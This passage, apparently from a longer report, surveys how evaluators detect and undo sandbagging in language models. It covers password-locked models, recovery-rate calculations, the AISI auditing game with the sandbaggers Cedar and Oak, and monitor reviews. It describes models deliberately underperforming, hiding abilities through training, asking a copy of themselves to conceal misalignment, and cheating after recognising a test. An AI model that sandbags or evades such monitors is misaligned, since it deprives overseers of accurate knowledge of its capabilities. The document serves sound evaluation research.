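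For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined the reasoning in 81 transcripts, using a GPT-5-based monitor and manual review. The monitor flagged seven runs for sandbagging, and METR judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

That detection rate makes it possible to estimate how much sandbagging METR could have missed. Only 31 of the 81 transcripts came from the tasks METR uses to measure capability, and the rest came from tests of misaligned or subversive behaviour. If the monitor catches 79% of cases and found none in 31 runs, sandbagging could still have occurred in up to about 12% of such runs. This assumes real sandbagging is as easy to detect as the artificial examples, but a model that never wrote down its intention would be much harder to catch.

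METR therefore also relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR did not verify these statements independently. It also compared the time horizon with the historical trend, other benchmarks and its own impressions of the model, and found them consistent. That comparison could reveal a model that had suddenly become much worse at METR's tasks. It would be less useful if the model also underperformed on the other benchmarks, or if its true ability had jumped ahead of the trend and sandbagging had lowered its score back to the trend.

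METR concluded that significant sandbagging was unlikely, but called its evidence weak and said it had no great way to rule sandbagging out. It expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise METR's tasks as tests.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR criticised Anthropic for providing very limited evidence of an upper bound on the model's autonomous capabilities. Anthropic's main evidence was a small survey of its own employees. METR also objected that the evidence about the model's ability to conceal its reasoning did not come from strong elicitation methods such as fine-tuning.

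For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire, and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also told METR about incidents of the model misbehaving during internal use, including attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. In effect, the incidents served as a positive control for OpenAI's monitoring. But they were an easy control, since METR describes the misbehaviour as fairly overt, and monitoring that catches clumsy concealment may miss skilled concealment. METR acknowledges that it may become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.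 It adds that traditional pre-release tests can't check for this, because checking requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

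## Models with a deliberately locked ability

METR suggests, but doesn't firmly require, trying an elicitation procedure on a password-locked model. Researchers train such a model to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. They can use the password to confirm that the model has the ability, then measure how much of it their procedure recovers without the password.

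*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) introduced the method. Without the password, the paper's models imitated a much weaker model, so they attempted the task poorly instead of refusing it.

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. Experiments with password-locked models therefore test whether a procedure finds abilities that some prompt could reveal, not how much more an attacker could get with better tools or a long training run.

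### Calculating a recovery rate

Suppose a locked model solves 70% of a set of programming problems with the password and 20% without it. Evaluators who don't use the password fine-tune the model, and it then solves 60%. The lock hid 50 percentage points and the fine-tuning brought back 40 of them, so the recovery rate is 80%. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, use the same formula:

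recovery rate = (elicited score − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

Dividing 60% by 70% would be simpler, but it would give a procedure that did nothing a recovery rate of 29%.

The recovery rate is only a rough estimate. If each score comes from 200 problems and the three scores are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 97%. The interval would be far wider if the lock lowered the score by only 10 points, so a useful lock has to lower it a lot.

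A further correction for multiple-choice questions is to measure recovery from the score that guessing would produce. Suppose a model's lock makes it choose wrong answers, so that it scores 5% without the password and 65% with it. If an elicitation procedure breaks the lock but leaves the model guessing among four options, the score rises to 25%. The formula then gives a recovery rate of 33%, although the model has shown no knowledge. Measuring from 25% instead gives the correct rate of zero.

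Evaluators could use the recovery rate to correct a new model's score. Suppose the new model scores 12% with ordinary prompts and 20% after the same fine-tuning. If fine-tuning recovers 80% of the hidden ability, the hidden part is 10 points and the model's full ability is about 22%. If it recovers only 40%, the full ability is about 32%. But the correction fails in the case where evaluators need it most, when fine-tuning adds nothing to the new model's score. The corrected score then stays the same whether the model had no hidden ability or the procedure failed completely.

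Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, which would inflate the recovery rate. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines the difference between teaching and eliciting. A simpler check is to give the same training to a model that lacks the ability. If that model improves about as much as the locked one, the training probably taught the task.

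### What fine-tuning recovered in 2024

Greenblatt and colleagues used a password to lock models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving math problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions, with no password in the prompts.

On the three tasks that require long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. A worked solution contains much more information than the letter of a correct option, and it is harder to memorise.

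With good demonstrations, the models scored nearly as well as they did with the password on every task except explaining mistakes in code. Greenblatt and colleagues think this task was an exception because the models could not imitate the reference explanations well. When the demonstrations came instead from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate, performance recovered almost fully on that task too.

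The code and mathematics demonstrations came from GPT-4, which was far more capable than the locked models. Evaluators of a leading model may have no stronger model to provide demonstrations, so Greenblatt and colleagues also used demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often gets the answer wrong. The locked models then outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of tests like Anthropic's on Claude 3, which relied on fine-tuning with demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

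Reinforcement learning is the obvious alternative because it only requires someone to recognise a good answer, not write one. In one version, researchers had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 solutions, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining mistakes. The method did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at mathematics.

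The difference comes from the number of lucky successes. A model that solves 1% of problems produces about six correct solutions in each round of 640, which training can build on. A model that solves one in 100,000 would have about a 73% chance of producing none in all 50 rounds. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations often made later reinforcement learning faster and more successful.

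The study also tested whether unlocking a model's ability in one subject unlocks it in others. Each model was trained on 512 demonstrations from a single subject, such as algebra, and tested on the rest. In mathematics, this worked as well as training on every subject. It usually worked on MMLU too, though results varied by subject. Unlocking also carried over between code and mathematics.

Surprisingly, the transfer occurred even when each subject had its own password. Compared with models that had a single password, however, these models did better without the password and worse with it, so some of the apparent transfer may reflect weak locks.

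The transfer result is encouraging for dangerous-capability evaluations because harmless demonstrations are easier to get than, say, correct instructions for making a pathogen. But these models had no goal of keeping the other subjects locked. Roger and Greenblatt, writing about the paper, warn that a scheming model, one that pursues hidden goals, might influence how its training generalises. It could learn to do well on algebra while continuing to fail at biology.

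### Prompts, steering and noise

Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights or to a training service, which outside evaluators don't always have. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore compared it with prompting and activation steering. They also used circuit breaking to build a tougher lock. This training changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers when the password is missing.

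On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the ability in both the ordinary locked models and the circuit-broken ones, but steering failed. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning brought it out in the circuit-broken model.

Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, and found that combining techniques helps. A later test of their two kinds of locked model complicates the recommendation. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared several methods on locks built into two versions of a Mistral model, a base version and one trained to follow instructions. These are the accuracies after elicitation:

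| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting the model's answer for it** | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| **Five solved examples in the prompt** | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| **Fine-tuning all weights** | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| **Fine-tuning with a small add-on (LoRA)** | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
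| **Adding noise to the weights** | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| **Adjusting selected attention heads** | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

These are raw accuracies rather than recovery rates, so methods can only be meaningfully compared within a column. No method comes first in every column. Giving the model five solved examples worked best of the listed methods on the ordinary base model but poorly on its circuit-broken counterpart. On that circuit-broken model, starting the answer with a phrase that commits the model to being correct scored more than twice as high as the solved examples. On the circuit-broken, instruction-trained model, both prompting techniques scored at about chance.

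Fine-tuning may have done badly on the password-locked models because it had too few examples. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main comparison, which was on models told to underperform, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Full fine-tuning also varied widely between runs on the password-locked base model. Its five runs averaged 28% with a standard deviation of 17 points, so a single run could have been far from the average.

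The last row of the table shows Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which adjusts some of the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between words. It compares the heads' activity when the model is underperforming with their activity when it is answering properly, then adjusts the heads whose connections changed most. The password would make the model answer properly, but an evaluator who had it wouldn't need the method. In place of password-unlocked answers, Niyigaba and colleagues therefore used the responses the model gave after they had started its answer for it.

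Adding noise is the simplest of these methods. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random numbers to all of a model's weights, reasoning that this might disrupt sandbagging before it destroyed the underlying ability. For models instructed to underperform, the best score with noise was 1.2 to 10.3 times the score without it, across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. For models told to do their best, this ratio never exceeded 1.07. They tested only one password-locked model, and its score rose 2.7-fold in a single measurement.

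A large jump in score under noise is a good warning sign of sandbagging, but it doesn't show how much the model can do or how much of that ability the noise recovered. The model with the 10.3-fold increase must have started below 10%, so even random guessing would have multiplied its score by at least 2.5. The absence of a jump is poor evidence that a model is honest, because noise scored 0% on the circuit-broken models.

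Tan and colleagues also found that whether an ability could be restored depended sharply on how it had been locked. They changed a model's internal activity at a single layer, along the direction that best separated honest answers from sandbagged ones. This restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs on models that had learned to sandbag through prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with a median recovery rate of 96%. The same method failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models.

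The 96% recovery rate probably overstates how well this procedure would work in real use. Tan and colleagues found the direction by recording each model's activity while it answered honestly, which was possible because they could get honest answers from their locked models whenever they wanted. An evaluator who suspects a real model of sandbagging has no such recording.

### Supervisors weaker than the model

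Greenblatt and colleagues' reinforcement learning relied on accurate grading, but when a model can do things its testers can't, they may mistake its wrong answers for right ones. Ryd and colleagues (2026) tested elicitation with this kind of unreliable grading in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*.

One team trained a capable model to sandbag on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, the model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and when told to sandbag it gave plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time. A second team tried to restore its performance using a weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or the even weaker Llama 3.1-8B. The first team knew how the second would train the model and could prepare for that.

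The Decoder gives these recovery figures:

| Training | Share of performance recovered |
|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers** | 85% to 94% |
| **Fine-tuning on answers from a supervisor at Llama 3.1-8B's level** | 40% on mathematics |
| **Fine-tuning on ten verified answers** | 83% to 99% |
| **Reinforcement learning alone** | Almost none on mathematics |
| **Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers, then reinforcement learning** | 88% to 99% |

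Reinforcement learning alone failed in two ways. With a weaker model as the judge, the sandbagging model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose but its accuracy did not. With only the ten verified answers to grade against, the judging was reliable, but the model never gave a correct answer, so there was nothing to reward. Researchers call the second failure exploration hacking. Roger and Greenblatt had described it in 2024, explaining that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries at least occasionally.

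Fine-tuning on demonstrations before reinforcement learning solved both problems well enough. Even poor demonstrations disrupted the model's habit of answering wrongly, and once it was making real attempts, reinforcement learning could improve those attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen a milder version of this when mediocre demonstrations helped their later reinforcement learning.

The ten verified answers recovered at least 83% of performance, about as much as a large supply of answers from GPT-4o-mini. This may be the most useful result for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a developer can afford ten correct solutions, even though they are expensive if each takes a virologist a week. Verified answers are no help for an ability that no human has yet, because nobody can write or verify them.

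All of this depends on the model being unable to distinguish training from ordinary use. Ryd and colleagues made some models able to tell the two apart, so that they could cooperate during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. With the weakest supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, reinforcement learning partly undid the gains from fine-tuning.

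This failure is more serious for a developer who wants the model to do useful work than for one who only wants to know what it can do. A model that cooperates during reinforcement learning has to give correct answers, and a single stretch of them is enough to show the ability. Evaluators should therefore score the model's answers during training as well as in the test afterwards. That works only if they can recognise a correct answer, which a weak supervisor has trouble doing.

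### Inferring from locked models to real ones

The main objection to password-locked models is that an artificial lock may be easier to overcome than a real failure of elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also cautions that it may be harder to elicit abilities from models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning.

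Hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from a password-locked model than from a real model that sandbags. The locked model can follow a simple rule that depends on one phrase, while a real model might sandbag for many reasons that vary with the context. The locked model was also trained to give good answers when the password is present, which may make its ability easier to recover than one that a model has never displayed. And because the lock is usually added in a short final round of training, another short round may be enough to remove it.

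Greenblatt and colleagues have some evidence on this last point from very small models trained on a toy task, applying sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the task before acquiring the lock, while others had the lock from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent. This increase isn't discouraging when few demonstrations are needed to begin with, but it would matter more if the same ratio held for a task where each demonstration takes an expert a week.

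Some of the locks were also fragile. On two of the four main tasks, locked models improved slightly when trained on the weak model's poor answers. Greenblatt and colleagues calculate that this accounts for only a small part of their results, but a lock that weakens when the model is trained on poor answers is not a very demanding test of elicitation.

Real sandbagging could be easier to undo in some respects. Roger and Greenblatt point out that more capable models generally learn from fewer examples, so a capable schemer might need fewer demonstrations than these small models did. Nobody can yet compare these models with a real case, because there is no confirmed instance of a leading model hiding a dangerous ability in this way.

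The usual reply to the objection is that an easy test is still worth running, because a method that fails it is inadequate. Invented numbers can illustrate how strong this reply is. Suppose half of all elicitation procedures would work on a real sandbagging model. Of these, 95% would also open an easy lock, but so would 60% of the procedures that would fail on the real model. Only 50% of the first group and 10% of the second would open a hard lock.

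| | Chance the procedure works on the real model, if it beats the lock | Chance it works on the real model, if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy lock** | 61% | 11% |
| **Hard lock** | 83% | 36% |

If abilities are easier to recover from password-locked models than from real ones, tests on locked models are much better for ruling out elicitation procedures than for approving them. Success barely raises the starting estimate of 50% that a procedure works, while failure nearly rules it out. A 95% recovery rate on an ordinary password-locked model is therefore only weak evidence for a procedure, and a procedure that recovers only 30% shouldn't be used to support any claim that an ability is absent.

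A procedure that fails against the hard lock still has a 36% chance of working on a real model, because the lock defeats many good procedures too. Circuit breaking may be such a lock. It deliberately scrambles the internal activity that steering and the single-layer edit from Tan et al. depend on, and a model that sandbags on its own may not do that. Their failure against circuit-broken models is a reason not to rely on these methods alone, but it doesn't show that they would fail on every real sandbagger.

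A lock can also be too hard to remove for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. Reinforcement learning failed on Greenblatt and colleagues' mathematics task because the locked model was imitating a model that almost never answered correctly. A real model that got 5% of answers right while sandbagging would give reinforcement learning plenty of correct answers to reinforce.

Evaluators can test their elicitation procedure on several locks, including some they didn't use while developing it, and report the recovery rate for each one separately. An average could hide a complete failure on one lock. For example, a procedure that recovers 95% of the locked ability on each of three locks and none on a fourth averages about 71%, even though it can't detect the fourth kind of hiding at all.

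These checks assume that the developer wants to find the ability. Roger and Greenblatt say that a developer trying to hide its model's abilities could probably rig the fine-tuning as well. A high recovery rate on someone else's locked model would not reveal this rigging.

Evaluators can get closer to the real case by locking an ability in a copy of the model they are testing, because a separate reference model may respond differently to prompts, tools and training. But they can only lock an ability the model has already shown. If the model has never completed a dangerous task, they have to lock something else, such as ordinary programming, and argue that a procedure that recovers programming would also have recovered the dangerous ability.

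## The UK AISI auditing game: when the control task is not the test task

Researchers at AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic tested elicitation on models with known faults. For one model, elicitation that succeeded on one task did not carry over to another. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025, one team built models that underperformed on particular tests, and another team had to identify those models.

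### The rules

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose five tests. Some of the models were sandbaggers, which here meant only that they scored below their ability on at least one test. The red team had to prove this with a password, as with the locked models described earlier. The password had to raise a sandbagger's score on some test by at least 10 percentage points, and the increase had to be statistically significant. The other models were benign, and none was allowed to score more than five percentage points below the model it came from on any of the tests.

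A blue team of about the same size played the evaluators. It didn't know which models were sandbaggers or how the red team had made them. It couldn't compare the five models with one another, because a real evaluator often has only one new model to test, but it could compare each with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model it knew to be benign.

The five tests were reasoning puzzles, code completion, graduate-level science questions, tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, and hacking exercises that require software tools. Only the hacking exercises resemble a dangerous-capability evaluation.

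For each model, the blue team estimated the probability that the model was sandbagging. To win, it had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, so it could not win by accusing every model or clearing every model. A referee also had to rate the clarity of the team's evidence for each accusation at least four out of seven.

The blue team had 160 person-hours for a first phase, in which it could not train the models, and 80 more for a second phase, in which it could. It received no feedback on its performance between the two phases.

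### One right, then two

| Model | What the model did | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cedar** | Underperformed on most tests | 25%, wrong | 96%, right |
| **Oak** | Underperformed on hacking only | 93%, right | 49%, wrong |
| **Baobab** | Benign | 92%, wrong | 92%, wrong |
| **Maple** | Benign | 91%, wrong | 49%, right |
| **Yew** | Benign | 95%, wrong | 95%, wrong |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have produced two or three correct answers on average.

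The blue team did worse in the first phase than the count suggests. It said it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy, but Cedar was a sandbagger. It rated Yew the most likely sandbagger because Yew was less capable than the team had expected, but Yew was essentially a copy of the small model the team had been told to trust. The team's verdict on Oak was correct partly by luck. Its strongest suspicion about Oak, at 92%, concerned the reasoning puzzles, where the password made no difference to Oak's score. It put the chance that Oak was sandbagging on hacking at 75%.

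Most of these judgments came from reading transcripts and trying different prompts, including psalms and instructions to do badly. Apparently unrelated prompts raised the scores of benign models about as much as those of sandbaggers, so the team never found a principled way to tell whether a gain was a sign of sandbagging.

The team also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for signs of dishonesty. As a positive control, it told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's score went up. On Oak the score did not go up, so the team ignored that probe. This was the right decision, because later analysis found that the probe couldn't distinguish Oak with the password from Oak without it. On Cedar, the probes correctly indicated deception across many tests, but even with the control, the team did not trust them enough to act on the result.

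The second-phase count is also less reliable than it looks, and the evidence from training is more informative than the game's score. The blue team put the chance that Oak was sandbagging on the reasoning puzzles at 60%, but the chance that it was sandbagging on anything at 49%, which is impossible. Its figures for Maple, 60% for tic-tac-toe and 49% overall, are inconsistent in the same way. The rules counted 50% or less as clearing a model, so the team may have picked 49% to fit them. The researchers think the team probably exaggerated its figures to improve its chances of winning.

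### One demonstration of the right task

In the second phase, the blue team mainly used on-distribution training, which means training on examples like the test questions. For each test, it found a question that the model kept getting wrong and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, kept getting right. It trained the model repeatedly on a single correct solution to that question, then reran the whole test.

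This restored both sandbaggers. The table gives their scores on every test where the password raised the score by at least eight points:

| Model and test | As submitted | With the password | Original model | After one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cedar, reasoning** | 75% | 90% | 89% | 92% |
| **Cedar, hacking** | 31% | 58% | 56% | 59% |
| **Cedar, science** | 37% | 45% | 49% | 54% |
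| **Cedar, tic-tac-toe** | 59% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| **Oak, hacking** | 28% | 41% | 56% | 64% |

The researchers obtained the Oak result after the game, when they already knew whether Oak was a sandbagger. During the game, the blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on a hacking exercise. The researchers believe that a gain this large would have persuaded the team that Oak was a sandbagger.

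Oak's figures also show that a password can be a poor measure of what a model is hiding. The password raised Oak's hacking score by 13 points and the demonstration raised it by 36, which would be a recovery rate of 277%. It seems more likely that the password unlocked only part of what Oak could do than that the demonstration taught Oak to hack, because the original model, given the same kind of training, reached 63%, almost the same as Oak's 64%. If the original model's score after training is used as the ceiling instead, the recovery rate is about 103% for Oak and between 88% and 106% for Cedar on the four tests in the table.

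Training on a task other than the test task helped Cedar much more than Oak. Training on a single science demonstration raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Demonstrations from every test except tic-tac-toe raised Cedar's scores on the other tests. For Oak, almost nothing carried over to other tests. One reasoning demonstration raised its reasoning score by seven points but did not raise its hacking score.

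The blue team had tried this during the game. It trained Oak on reasoning and on code, saw no improvement in hacking, lowered its suspicion about hacking from 75% to 45%, and then wrongly cleared the model.

Training against refusals did not recover either sandbagger's hidden abilities. The team trained the models on about 4,000 examples of answering harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's test scores improved, and scores on most tests fell. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities with this kind of training, but often with examples much closer to the tests.

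### How a passed control would have misled

Suppose an evaluator receives Oak without knowing its history and uses code completion and science questions as control tasks. Oak scores 53% on code completion and 49% on the science questions, slightly better than the model it came from, which scores 48% on each. Oak passes both controls, so the set-up seems to work and the model seems to be trying. Oak then scores 28% on the hacking exercises, and the evaluator reports that it is a decent programmer and a weak hacker, even though one demonstration would have raised its hacking score to 64%.

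A more careful evaluator might also test the elicitation procedure by training Oak on one code demonstration and checking that its code score rises. The code score rises from 53% to 59%, but the hacking score does not change. The evaluator now appears to have good evidence that the procedure works and found no hidden hacking ability. Checking for refusals would add to this false confidence, because the refusals would be gone and the hacking score would still be low.

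Each of these controls correctly shows that the model makes an effort on code, that training can improve its code, or that it no longer refuses. The mistake is to assume that the same holds for hacking. In the notation used earlier, q was fairly high for Cedar and close to zero for Oak, and an evaluator cannot know in advance which of the two a new model resembles.

A control more like the hacking test might have helped. The only other test that needed software tools was tic-tac-toe, on which Oak scored 37% without the password and 39% with it, while the original model scored 100%. A strict control filter would have discarded Oak's hacking result because of those scores. That would have been correct, but for the wrong reason, because many of the tic-tac-toe runs timed out and the researchers left that test out of the game for Oak. The same control would have counted against Yew, a benign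 model with the same problem.

On-distribution training avoids this problem because it uses the test task itself, so nobody has to argue that another task can stand in for it. The researchers recommend it as the short-term remedy for sandbagging in dangerous-capability evaluations.

### Gains in models with nothing to hide

A large gain after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging, because benign models sometimes improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab's science score from 55% to 65%, and the blue team kept accusing it of sandbagging there. The trusted reference model also gained 10 points on reasoning. On tic-tac-toe, Baobab went from 28% to 98% and Maple from 5% to 59%. The tic-tac-toe gains are easy to explain, because the opponent always makes the same replies and a model can win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

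The method may explain part of the smaller gains. The team measured each model before training and at five points during it, then kept the best result. If a model didn't change at all and each measurement had an independent random error of about three points, the best of the six would be nearly four points above the first on average. Measurements on the same questions have related errors, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it always biases the result towards a gain.

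Excluding tic-tac-toe, no benign model gained more than 10 points on any test, while the sandbaggers gained at least 17 on every test where the password raised their scores by eight points or more. On those tests, a rule that flagged gains above 15 points would have separated the sandbaggers from the benign models perfectly. But such a rule is easy to find once one knows which models are sandbagging, and with only two sandbaggers, there is little reason to expect it to work on the next set of models.

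After the game, the researchers also tried adding random noise to the models' weights, and the results were even harder to interpret. On average, the best score with noise was 1.09 times the original on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times the original on tasks where it performed well. The researchers had typically seen scores double in models that were only told to sandbag.

A ten-point gain in an honest model is a serious problem for an evaluator trying to find out whether a model deceived its testers. Such false alarms matter less in measuring what a model can do, because someone who can retrain the model could get the same gain, so the evaluator can report the higher score whether or not the model was deceptive. Tic-tac-toe is an exception, because playing a memorised sequence of moves isn't evidence of skill at the game. Evaluators can guard against this by testing on problems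 that the demonstration doesn't solve.

### Concentrated underperformance

Joshua Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, distinguishes between unconcentrated and concentrated underperformance. Underperformance in a capability evaluation is unconcentrated if it would probably also appear during the developer's general instruction-following training. Clymer's example is reluctance to do harm, which that training will probably remove everywhere if it includes a few dangerous tasks. Concentrated underperformance affects only the few tasks that matter most, perhaps including the evaluation itself, so it may never appear in general training.

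Developers can respond by training the model on the dangerous task, which requires one set of tasks for training and another for testing the result. Clymer argues that this works only if a model that would sandbag on the test set would also sandbag on the training set, and if the training then removes the sandbagging. The first condition matters because training cannot correct sandbagging that does not occur during training.

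The usual way to meet the first condition is to draw both sets at random from the same pool. With enough tasks, any kind of task that the model sandbags on will appear in both sets. But developers may have very few dangerous tasks. Clymer imagines ten, split evenly between the sets, where a task that tests whether models will collude ends up in the test set. If the model fails that task, the developer cannot conclude that it is unable to collude, because collusion may be the one ability it is hiding.

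If a model sandbags on one of ten tasks, a random split puts that task in the test set half the time, and in those cases the model is never trained on it. If the model sandbags on three tasks, all three end up in the test set only about 8% of the time. So a random split gives fairly good protection against a model like Cedar but very little against one like Oak.

Developers may also keep the two sets different on purpose, to avoid teaching the model the skill they want to measure. But this increases the risk that the model sandbags only on the test. Auditors who trained on reasoning and tested on hacking would have had little risk of accidentally teaching the model to hack, but they would have missed Oak.

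Clymer raises another problem, which he credits to Fabien Roger. Demonstrations usually come from a person or another model, so a model that can recognise its own writing could imitate them faithfully during training and still underperform when it writes its own answers. One remedy is to splice human passages into the model's text at irregular points, so that the model can't predict which parts it will have to write itself.

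Clymer also gives reasons why developers might notice narrow sandbagging, where a model deliberately fails on only a few tasks. The model's scores might fall below the trend set by earlier models, and it would be hard for the first models that sandbag to calibrate their failures to a smooth curve. The pattern of scores might also look odd, since models usually do worse on harder problems. If a model sandbagged on many tasks instead, a whole company of engineers would be trying to make it better at them.

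The auditing game fits this dilemma quite well, although it offers only one example of each kind. Cedar failed broadly, and the blue team considered it the safest of the five models until training exposed it. Oak failed narrowly and looked slightly odd. It beat the small reference model by 19 points on reasoning, 14 on code and 19 on science, but by only 7 on hacking. The blue team also noticed Oak repeatedly failing to use its tools correctly. The team was right to be suspicious, but it dropped the suspicion because of a test on other tasks.

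Clymer admits that odd patterns are much harder to spot when nobody knows what to expect. His example is a model's ability to manipulate its own internal activity to fool a probe, which has no obvious normal score. New dangerous abilities have the same problem, because earlier models provide no trend to compare them with. He also argues that the models of the time were barely capable of this kind of deceptive reasoning, but that argument weakens with every generation. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that hid an ability throughout reinforcement learning while performing normally on related tasks. Training on correct examples quickly recovered the ability.

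### How far the game generalises

Both sandbaggers came from one base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so other models might respond differently. In a forum post about the *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* paper, the researchers say that better communication between the AISI and FAR.AI halves of the red team could have prevented this.

The numbers are also very small. There were ten models, including those in an easier practice game, and one blue team, and the researchers say they cannot estimate detection rates. In the main game, training on one demonstration restored two out of two sandbaggers. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a method that fails on as many as 78% of such models. Oak is the only evidence that training on other tasks can fail. This one case is enough to refute the claim that such training always carries over, but not to estimate how often it fails.

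These models may not resemble a real sandbagger. The red team trained the underperformance in directly, so Cedar and Oak never had to decide when to fail or work out how. A real model might have to reason about this in writing, where a monitor could catch it. The earlier caution about locked models also applies, since a real sandbagger's abilities may be harder to recover. The researchers say in their forum post that their sandbaggers were probably too similar to benign models that had been poorly elicited. That would make detection harder than it should be, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the blue team's defeat.

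On-distribution training may also be impractical for the evaluations that matter most. Many current models have their own style of reasoning, and training them on another model's solutions could disrupt it. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct demonstrations to train on. If nobody can reliably grade the results either, evaluators can't use reinforcement learning and would have to train on tasks they can check and hope that the effect carries over, which it did not with Oak.

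### AISI's review of its past tests

None of this shows that models sandbag in real evaluations, and AISI has looked for signs that they do. In a research update from AISI's White Box Control team, Bloom and Cooney and their colleagues describe a search through 2,700 records of agents attempting cyber and autonomy tests between January and March 2025. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to flag possible sandbagging, awareness of being tested, and refusals that might conceal sandbagging, and then read the flagged records themselves:

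| | Flagged by the monitor | Confirmed by a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Sandbagging** | 12 | 0 |
| **Awareness of being tested** | 17 | 2 |
| **Refusal** | 16 | 3 |

In one record, the task was to rent a computer online and connect to it. The model made an honest attempt but kept getting errors. It then found the files that simulated the website, realised it was in a test, and searched them for the answer, without success. Awareness of the test led the model to try to cheat, which would have raised its score if it had worked. The three refusals, which AISI calls soft refusals, are a more ordinary concern.

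As a positive control for its monitor, the team told various models to underperform, checked about 100 of the resulting transcripts by hand, and found that the monitor caught 84% of the sandbagging. If the monitor caught the same share of real cases, finding none in 2,700 records would put the true rate below about 0.13%, at 95% confidence.

But this control was easy because the instructions told the models to be explicit about the flaws they introduced and to leave notes about their strategy. A model that was sandbagging for its own reasons would have no reason to do either. If a model sandbagged without saying so on one important task that accounted for 20 of the 2,700 records, a monitor that caught only 5% of such records would miss all 20 more than a third of the time. The blue team also found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, which is further evidence that sandbagging need not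 leave visible traces, at least when someone has trained the model to sandbag.

Bloom and Cooney accept that either the models were not sandbagging or the team failed to catch them. They consider it unlikely that models of that period could sandbag reliably without mentioning it, but they cannot decisively rule it out. That seems a fair judgment for early 2025, but it would be a mistake to apply it unchanged to the much more capable models released since.

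Later evidence also suggests that deliberate sandbagging was rare in the models tested. According to CMS's *New Frontier AI Trends Report released*, a law firm's summary of AISI's findings, models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but AISI had not yet seen them attempt it spontaneously. METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max found only false alarms. These findings are weaker evidence that any particular low score is accurate, because Oak behaved normally on every scored test except the one that mattered.

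## Developers' evidence that their own tests would have worked

Outside evaluators such as METR and AISI usually have limited access to a model and limited time with it. A developer can retrain its own model as often as it likes and plant faults in copies, so it is better placed to show that a test would have detected an ability or a hidden goal. OpenAI tried to maximise the dangerous abilities of its gpt-oss models before releasing them, and Anthropic has tested its alignment audits on models with planted faults.

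### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

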